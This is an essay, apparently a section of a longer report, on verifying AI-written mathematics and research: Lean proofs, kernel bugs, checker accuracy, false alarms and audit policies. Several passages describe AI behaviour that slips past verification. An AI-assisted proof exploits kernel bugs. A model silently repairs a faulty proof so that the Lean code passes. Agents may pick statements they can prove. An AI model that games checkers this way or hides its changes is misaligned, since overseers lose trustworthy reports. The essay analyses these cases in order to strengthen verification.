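OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 made these questions urgent. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) says the papers claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in 17 branches of mathematics. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. Nobody could read so many papers closely in a few weeks, so people looked to the Lean code for reassurance.

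About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. But Buzzard found that for around 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it released some of the code before it was complete. DeMillo and Lipton put the number of machine-verified papers at only 162, perhaps because they count differently.

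In November 2026, Buzzard published four tests for deciding whether a Lean proof, especially an AI-written one, establishes what its authors claim. Eight days later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis gave people an opportunity to apply them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof passed all four:

1. *The formal statement matches the intended claim.* The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had examined it.
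2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it on their own machines.
3. *The code proves that statement and not a similar one.* Two separate tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with Mathlib's statement.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several kernels checked an exported copy, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

The first test can be harder than it looks. Buzzard gives the example of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean will still compile the statement, because it checks only that a statement is well formed, but it won't compile any proof of it.

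The second test can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes.

The Riemann case was unusually favourable because other people had written the statement years before Alpöge had a proof. An agent that writes both the statement and the proof may choose a statement it can prove. A research program can avoid this by having somebody else write the statement first, but only if it knows in advance what it wants to prove.

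*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a similar test of the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, so a program needs to record which version checked each proof. The collection is small, but its problems were in wording and maintenance, not logic.

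### A bug in the kernel

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" on 25 July, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had omitted a check on part of one kind of definition. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

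The bug gives little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in the usual way, because the elaborator performs the missing check before it sends a definition to the kernel. Only code that bypassed the elaborator could exploit the bug. AI-written code might do this without anyone intending it, because an AI that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it is in effect searching for bugs in Lean.

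A kernel bug is a serious common-cause error. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one false theorem in a shared library could let an agent prove anything. DeMillo and Lipton call this danger a "Single Point of Collapse". But the error is much easier to repair than one in empirical research. After fixing the kernel, people can rerun it on every stored proof, and any proof that relied on the bug will fail. They don't have to repeat experiments or decide which conclusions still have support.

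A separately written kernel called nanoda also accepted the false proof. According to de Moura, the copy of nanoda was a week old and had its own, unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The false proof exploited both this bug and the one in the official kernel. DeMillo and Lipton instead attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". The release note from Lean (2026) also states that nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, did have it, because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official one.

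Kumar believes the proof fitted both bugs by coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Running a second kernel is therefore weaker protection if an AI can look up the known faults of both kernels and the user hasn't installed the latest versions.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, is doubtful about second checkers. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and the second checker nanoda caught every one the AI found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that somebody believed, but they show that a second kernel can catch real faults in the first.

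By October, the developers had a kernel, con-leche, that was proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

Some circularity remains because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A compiler bug could also make con-leche misbehave. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. Both versions, which use different compilers, would have to accept an invalid proof for it to go undetected. Some trust is still needed, but an undetected kernel error is now much less likely than a wrong statement or definition.

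### When the prose and the code differ

OpenAI published its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as both an English paper and Lean code. The theorem is that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the theorem Lean checked is correct, but object that the code does not follow the paper and so cannot show that the paper's own argument is right.

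Bastounis and colleagues give two examples where the paper and the Lean code differ, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong in either. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds on an effect of pressure and prove them by different methods.

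A simpler example shows how a real error could go undetected. GPT-6 Astra was asked to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was right.

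A model that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the prose, so a translation that repairs a wrong argument still counts as a success. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ambiguity causes trouble in ordinary papers.

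People who write formal proofs often change the argument on purpose. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a project on sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal spheres together as densely as possible. The team replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument that was easier to write in Lean. This suggests that a difference between a published proof and its Lean version need not be a defect.

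One could also treat the code as the original and the paper as a translation. Villatoro (2026) takes this approach in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, describing OpenAI's solution as written in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues reply that translating from Lean into prose raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to check that the prose matches the code.

Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. Anyone who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean code. The paper's bound with m + 4 derivatives is unverified, though the version with m + 5 is safe to use. A research agent that builds on such work should therefore import the lemma from the Lean library rather than copy it from the paper.

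Formalising a proof can still expose a real gap. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long argument that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and suggested formalising it in Lean. When Fukui did so with the help of AI agents, the last step forced him to state separately a claim that his manuscript had never proved. This gap became visible because it was too hard to fill, whereas the model had easily corrected the mistake in the polynomial proof and so never mentioned it. An agent that translates a proof should therefore report every place where it changed the argument.

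### Whether a proof needs human readers

DeMillo and Lipton have a broader objection. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and teaching it, and by using it elsewhere. In their new essay, they argue that a checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, that it passed. They don't think it functions as a proof at all, because it doesn't explain why the theorem is true or offer a technique that other people can use.

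Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces illustrates the role of readers. In the formula, the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but the total is 0 for a picture frame, which has a hole, and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside. Euler had not stated that his shapes had no holes or cavities, and mathematicians argued for about a century before settling the definition. A proof assistant would reject a proof that covered the picture frame, but people would still have to decide which shapes the theorem ought to cover.

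The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) similarly complains that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, which is one reason he released only the code and a four-page note. But people have begun to understand the proof. Fukui reports that within days others had produced a version about 150 times shorter and a 265-page guide, although the guide leaves 13 of the hypotheses it uses unproved.

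Fukui agrees that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process, but argues that this process no longer needs to include checking the logic. People still need to decide what the formal statement should be before the proof, and to understand why it is true afterwards. This seems right for research that builds on earlier theorems. A later proof can safely use a true lemma that nobody understands, so a lack of understanding does not by itself make errors accumulate.

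Understanding helps people notice that a definition is wrong or that a theorem answers the wrong question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that every chain of checks ends with a person judging that a formal object means what people think it means. Better automation makes that judgement more important, because if agents prove thousands of theorems from one set of definitions, a single misjudgement could make all of them misleading.

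### Code, algorithms and claims about the world

Machine-checked proof also works for computer programs, because people can define a program's behaviour mathematically. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved that the code was correct for every possible input. Tests can cover only some inputs. A proof can show that an algorithm always gives the right answer, or that it finishes within a certain number of steps.

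A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal description of what the program should do. The specification for a compression program might require that decompressing a compressed file restore the original. A program that returned every file unchanged would meet that specification without compressing anything. A reader's comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests that making proofs easier to produce will help, because people can then revise a specification and prove the program correct again with little effort.

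Research programs could use such proofs to remove some silent errors. In the protein case, Chang's program swapped the two measurements in each pair. Nobody could have proved that it kept them in the right order, and the failed attempt would have revealed the bug. But this would have worked only if the specification included the order and the raw files labeled the measurements correctly.

A claim about the world can enter a formal argument only as an assumption. Suppose that R4's detector examines 1,000 of the model's answers and flags 12. An agent could use Lean to prove the following:

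1. Assume that the detector flags at least 80% of the lies in any set of answers.
2. If the set contains L lies, the detector flags at least 0.8 × L of them.
3. It flagged 12 answers in all, so 0.8 × L is at most 12.
4. Therefore L is at most 15, and no more than 1.5% of the answers are lies.

The kernel can check steps 2 to 4, but not the assumption in step 1, which comes from an experiment on R1's labels. If those labels count consistent concealment as honest, the detector might catch only 5% of the lies. The 12 flagged answers could then be among 240 lies, and the formal theorem would still be correct, because it is conditional on the detector catching 80%.

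Writing the argument in Lean would still have some value, because the 80% figure would appear as a hypothesis in the statement, and an agent could not omit it by accident. An agent could also add the hypothesis that the 1,000 answers resemble those the model will give in real use. But only experiments and human judgement can show whether these hypotheses are true.

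## Choosing which intermediate results to verify

A proof assistant can quickly check every step of a proof, but checking an experiment may take as long as doing it and can still miss an error, so a research program has to choose which results to check. Checks are most worthwhile, for the time and effort they take, where an error is likely, would do a lot of harm to later results, and would probably be found by the check.

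### What a check is worth

The expected value of checking one result is:

value = p × d × H − (1 − p) × f × L − c

- p is the probability that the result contains an error.
- d is the probability that the check finds the error if there is one.
- H is the harm that the program avoids by finding it, including harm to the results that depend on it.
- f is the probability that the check raises a false alarm about a sound result.
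- L is the loss from a false alarm, such as the time agents spend re-examining sound work.
- c is the cost of the check itself.

H, L and c have to be in the same unit, such as hours of work. A program that doesn't have time for every worthwhile check should start with those that bring the most benefit (the first term minus the second) per hour of checking.

H depends on where the result sits in the dependency graph. Suppose, as before, that each of the five results has a 5% chance of containing a new mistake and that either R3 or R4 is enough to support R5. R5 is then sound with probability 0.898. Suppose also that a perfect check finds any new mistake in a result and agents then repair it.

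1. If agents check R1, its factor of 0.95 becomes 1. R5 is sound with probability 0.9951 × 0.95 = 0.945.
2. If they check R3 instead, the route through R3 can fail only at R2, which has probability 0.05. Both routes then fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and R5 is sound with probability 0.95 × 0.9975 × 0.95 = 0.900.

| Results checked | Chance that R5 is sound | Gain (percentage points) |
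|---|---|---|
| None | 89.81% | |
| R1 | 94.54% | 4.73 |
| R2 | 90.02% | 0.21 |
| R3 | 90.02% | 0.21 |
| R4 | 90.25% | 0.44 |
| R5 | 94.54% | 4.73 |
| R2, R3 and R4 | 90.25% | 0.44 |
| R1 and R5 | 99.51% | 9.70 |

Both lines of evidence start from R1's labels and end in R5's reasoning, so the conclusion depends on R1 and R5 whichever line is used. If R2, R3 or R4 is wrong, one line of evidence can still support the conclusion. Even a check that found only one in twenty of the possible mistakes in R1 would help more than a perfect check of R3.

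Counting dependents would pick out R1, which two other results use directly, but it would miss R5, the final inference, which no other result uses. R5 is still worth checking early, because the deployment decision depends on it and no later research will test it. R1 and R5 also involve more judgement than training a detector does, so they are probably more likely than average to be wrong. If R5 needed both R3 and R4, a perfect check of any one of the five results would raise R5's chance of being sound from 77.4% to 81.5%. The choice would then depend on which result was most likely to be wrong and which was easiest to check.

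Under the full formula, some checks are not worth doing. Suppose that an unsound R5 would waste 1,000 hours of the program's work. A fault in R1 lowers R5's chance of being sound from 94.5% to zero, so H is 945 hours. A fault in R3 lowers it only from 90.0% to 85.7%, so H is 43 hours. Suppose also that each check takes 10 hours, finds 80% of faults, and wrongly flags about 10% of sound results, and that each false alarm wastes 20 hours. Checking R1 then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 945 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 − 10, or about 26 hours on average. The same check of R3 loses about 10 hours. It would be worthwhile only if other projects were going to use R3 and a fault in it would waste at least another 255 hours of their work.

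The value of d depends on the kind of fault and is lowest for errors that come from blind spots the checker shares with the author.

Some checks cover several results at once. If agents test R4's detector on a model they have trained to conceal a known fact, a failure could come from R4 or from R1's labels. A test that exposed every fault in both would raise R5's chance of being sound to 95%, slightly more than a perfect check of R1 would. But after a failure, agents would still have to work out which of the two was at fault.

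### How often to check

A check also becomes less useful as more work builds on the result, because finding an error then means redoing more of that work. Computer engineers face a similar problem when deciding how often to save the state of a long calculation. J. W. Young published a simple rule for this in 1974. Let T be the time between saves, C the time each save takes, and μ the average time between crashes.

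1. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the machine's time.
2. A crash happens on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work. With one crash every μ hours, this wastes a fraction T/(2μ) of the time.
3. The total waste is C/T + T/(2μ). The two terms have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal.
4. Setting them equal gives T² = 2Cμ, so the best interval is T = √(2Cμ).

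Silent errors change how often a program should save its state. The program has to verify its state before each save. If verifying takes time V, saving takes time C, and the program saves once every period T, these steps take up a fraction (V + C)/T of the running time. An error also stays hidden until the next verification, so the program loses the whole period, instead of half of it on average as it would if errors were detected immediately. With a mean time μ between errors, this loses a fraction T/μ of the running time. The total loss is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives T = √((V + C)μ).

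Aupy and colleagues derive Young's rule in the same way and also count the whole period as lost when there is one verification per save. *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) also extends Young's rule by adding a verification before each save. Both rules are approximations that work best when saving and verifying take much less time than μ.

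Aupy and colleagues consider a machine with 100,000 components that each fail once a century on average, so the machine fails on average every 8.76 hours, or 525.6 minutes. If a save takes 10 minutes, Young's rule gives a best interval between saves of √(2 × 10 × 525.6), or about 103 minutes, and the machine wastes about 20% of its time, not counting restarts. If the errors are silent and verification also takes 10 minutes, the best interval is still 103 minutes, but the waste doubles to about 39%. If verification took only one minute, the best interval would be 76 minutes and the waste 29%.

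Research agents can usually save their files almost instantly, so nearly all the time a checkpoint takes goes to verification. Suppose that an agent makes one silent error per 200 hours of work and that verification takes two hours. The best interval between verifications is √(2 × 200), or 20 hours, with 10% of the time going to verification and 10% to redoing work. The estimate of how often errors occur need not be precise. If they actually occurred every 50 hours, the best interval would be 10 hours, and verification and redoing work would take 40% of the agent's time. Keeping the 20-hour interval would raise that to only 50%.

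Verification in research also misses errors. If each verification finds only half of the errors, an error survives for two periods on average, and the best interval falls from 20 hours to about 14. The agent also needs to keep older copies, because the latest one may contain an error that the last verification missed. Benoit, Herault and colleagues study a scheme for detectors that miss some errors. When a verification finds an error, the program returns to its oldest saved copy, and it deletes that copy only after a later verification passes.

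Aupy and colleagues find that saving several times between verifications can be more efficient when a save takes much less time than a verification. In one of their examples, a save takes six seconds and a verification takes 100, and the best pattern is one verification for every three saves. If the verification fails, the program goes back through the saved copies until it finds a sound one. A research program with 32 unverified copies could find where the error entered with about five verifications by testing the middle copy and repeatedly halving the range.

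The analogy is imperfect because Young's rule assumes that a failure sends the whole calculation back to one saved state, whereas a research program with a dependency graph can redo only the affected results. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes the formula's accuracy for software that restarts selectively as an open question. The rule also assumes that every hour of work is equally risky and that lost time is the only harm. Verifying at regular intervals may suit routine experiments, but agents should verify R1 as soon as they finish it, before anyone starts on R2 or R4.

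### How well automated checkers find errors

A checker's recall is the share of real errors that it finds, which is d in the formula. Its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real.

The recall of AI checkers has improved quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) needed to check 1,000 AI-written economics papers on the effects of government policies. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they classified research errors in a system called CRED and built a benchmark that measures the share of these errors a checker finds. The first reasoning models had a recall of about 30%. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five errors in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The price of the cheapest checker with 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year. Because d is now much higher and c much lower, many checks that were not worth running in 2025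 are worth running now.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, as many AI-written papers do. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show when a person could safely skip a review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether reported errors were real, but they measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5 high. The precision results and the 99% recall therefore come from different checkers, and one checker may not achieve both.

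Testers plant errors so that they know what a checker should find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses this method because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. But the method measures recall much better than precision. If a checker reports an error that the testers did not plant, the report may be a false alarm or a real error that the original authors missed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, acknowledges this problem. It also warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, and suggests weighting each kind of error by how often it occurs in a random sample of papers.

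The mix of error types in a benchmark could greatly affect the recall it measures. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice faulty citations in legal documents. They nearly always noticed a citation to the wrong case, but when the citation named the right case and the wrong passage, they found only 36.5–60.6% of the errors in court opinions. Models often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic. The study included older models such as GPT-4o, so current models may do better. Still, a benchmark made up mostly of wrong-case citations would overstate recall for any model with this weakness.

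Precision also depends on how common errors are. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) corrupted 15% of the records in datasets of scientific measurements taken from published papers, then tested several ways of finding errors.

| Check | Share of errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Do the numbers in the record satisfy a known physical relation? | 33% | 99.8% |
| Do other sources report a similar value? | 58% | 98% |
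| Does a language model find a problem? | 72% | 84% |
| All checks together | 81% | 85% |

The physical check was nearly always right, but many records lacked the extra quantities it needed. The combined checks found every error of unit or scale, and most of the errors they missed had produced plausible values. The language model flagged 2.5% of the correct records. If 2% of the records had been wrong instead of 15%, only about 37% of its flags would have been correct. A reliable checker can therefore start to produce mostly false alarms as the research it checks improves.

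### 872 alleged errors in astrophysics

False alarms caused a public dispute in November 2026. In a widely shared post, Casey Handmer reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. The accompanying website described an audit of about 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that nearly all of these were only screened superficially, for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot-written text, and that the screening found very little. The 872 errors, about 1.3 per paper, came from a detailed check of 659 papers.

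Greg Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the alleged errors in papers that Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper's claim that its galaxy simulations matched observations. Claude objected that the match relied on mixing different calibrations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generously worded, but supported by the evidence and not an error. Claude's proposed correction also relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain.

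Durrett concludes that many of the 872 alleged errors were the AI's own mistakes, and that people ended up spending their time correcting the AI. Torrey looked at only a few papers, chosen because they were familiar, so those checks don't show how many of the 872 are real. Before the announcement, experts could have judged a random sample of 50 alleged errors and estimated the percentage that were real to within about 14 percentage points.

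The project sensibly started its detailed checks with the 200 most-cited papers, where an error could have misled the most later work. But a false alarm about a heavily cited paper also does more damage, because more researchers may stop trusting a sound result.

### How a false alarm can discard sound work

Suppose a program checks 1,000 results, of which 50 are faulty, with a checker that finds 99% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound results. The checker flags about 49 or 50 faulty results and 95 sound ones, so only about a third of its flags are correct. If the program withdrew every flagged result, it would withdraw nearly twice as many sound results as faulty ones, along with everything that depended on them. For example, a false alarm about R1 would also lead it to withdraw R2 through R5.

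A second check of the flagged results solves much of this problem. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 49 faulty results and 9 or 10 sound ones fail both checks. About 84% of the results that fail both are therefore faulty, and the program misses only about one of the 50 faults. The second check covers about 145 results instead of 1,000, so it can be slower and more careful, perhaps done by a person.

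A false alarm does more damage if an agent "corrects" a sound result and makes it wrong. In the same example, checking would create more errors than it removed if agents spoiled more than about half of the 95 sound results the checker flagged. If only 1% of results were faulty, spoiling just one in ten of the wrongly flagged results would cancel the benefit.

When a check and a result disagree, the check may be at fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. Most of the cases they audited came from a faulty grader, a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question. After the physicists repaired or removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. An agent that discarded every answer contradicting the original answer key would have lost much correct work.

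A program can limit the damage from mistaken error reports by requiring the checker to give evidence that another agent can test, such as an input on which the code fails or a recalculation that gives a different number. Until somebody has tested that evidence, agents could mark the result as needing verification instead of deleting or rewriting it.

### Policies for deciding what to check

The formula needs estimates that a program may not have, so managers may prefer a simple policy. The table shows how five kinds of policy would treat the two most important results in the example.

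| Policy | R1 | R5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Checked | Checked | Cost and false alarms |
| Audit a random 20% of results | Checked one time in five | Checked one time in five | Misses most faults |
| Check surprising results | Probably not checked | Probably not checked | Misses errors that agree with expectations |
| Check heavily used results | Checked once other results use it | Not checked | Acts late and ignores the final conclusion |
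| Check at fixed stages | Checked if finishing a dataset counts as a stage | Checked before release | Errors can spread between stages |

Checking everything works well when checks are quick and almost never raise false alarms, as with Lean or a test that a file has the right columns. It works poorly with a checker that flags 10% of sound results, because a chain of 20 sound results would have only a 12% chance of passing without a false alarm. The most thorough version, used in some computer hardware, runs every calculation three times and keeps the majority answer. Aupy and colleagues point out that this uses at least two-thirds of the machine's capacity for duplicate work, more than verification and checkpoints waste in the vast majority of their examples.

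Random audits are poor for finding a particular fault but good for estimating how common faults are. If a thorough audit of 59 randomly chosen results finds no errors, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the program's results are faulty. The other selective policies can't give this estimate, because the results they choose are not typical. Agents also can't predict which results a random audit will cover, so they have less opportunity to prepare only those.

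Surprise is a useful sign of error, but agents that check only surprising results would show the bias that Feynman described in measurements of the electron's charge. Agents can reduce this bias by choosing the check before they see the result, or by checking one expected result for every surprising one.

Choosing which results to check by how often they are reused focuses checks on shared premises, but the count should include expected uses as well as past ones. If agents wait to check R1 until several results have used it, they may already have spent 75 hours on the training runs for R3. Checks at fixed stages avoid this delay if one stage comes before any long experiment. They can also cover the final inference, which a count of uses would leave out.

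### MatHarness

Some systems combine these policies. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that plan, run and write up research in computational materials science. The agents make small trial runs before any large calculation. A separate auditor agent reviews the work in response to events such as the end of a major stage, contradictory evidence, repeated failures, heavy spending, a new scientific claim or an attempt to finish. It also periodically recomputes the main results with a different model of the forces between atoms. The auditor can ask for another test, change the plan, reject a claim, return to an earlier state or refer the question to a person.

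Fei and colleagues tested the system on an open question about copper–zinc alloys, which industry uses to make methanol. The question was how molecules on the metal's surface affect whether zinc atoms move to the surface. The project took several weeks and about 970 hours of GPU time. The auditor blocked a comparison between crystal faces because the agents had used different numerical settings for each face. The agents then adopted a uniform setting and turned the check into a program that ran on all later comparisons.

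The most important audit concerned the main claim in the draft paper. The agents had found that a molecule called formate drew zinc to the surface on one crystal face and drove it away on another, and they attributed the difference to the shape of the faces. The auditor noticed that formate also covered the first face more than twice as densely as the second. The agents then ran further calculations and found that formate drew zinc to the surface on both faces at low coverage, and that the effect reversed on the second face only at higher coverage. They withdrew their explanation before publication. The mistake was in what the agents inferred from the original calculations, as a mistake in R5 would be, so repeating those calculations would not have revealed it.

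The success rate of such audits is unknown. Fei and colleagues ran the project once and did not compare it with the same system without an auditor. People also intervened 16 times, including once to move computing time to the formate calculations. In a separate test, the system caught all four planted flaws and passed all four sound cases, while a language model without tools caught two flaws and passed no sound cases. But with only four sound cases, a system with a false alarm rate of about 50% could still have raised no false alarms by chance.

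The project also checked for surprising results. A person had told the agents to set aside any result in which a molecule changed zinc's preference for the surface by more than 0.5 electronvolts, because changes that large usually meant the simulated surface had rearranged itself. The rule removed eight results. One of the calculations that later corrected the claim about formate gave a change of 0.65 electronvolts, so the rule would have removed it too if applied strictly.
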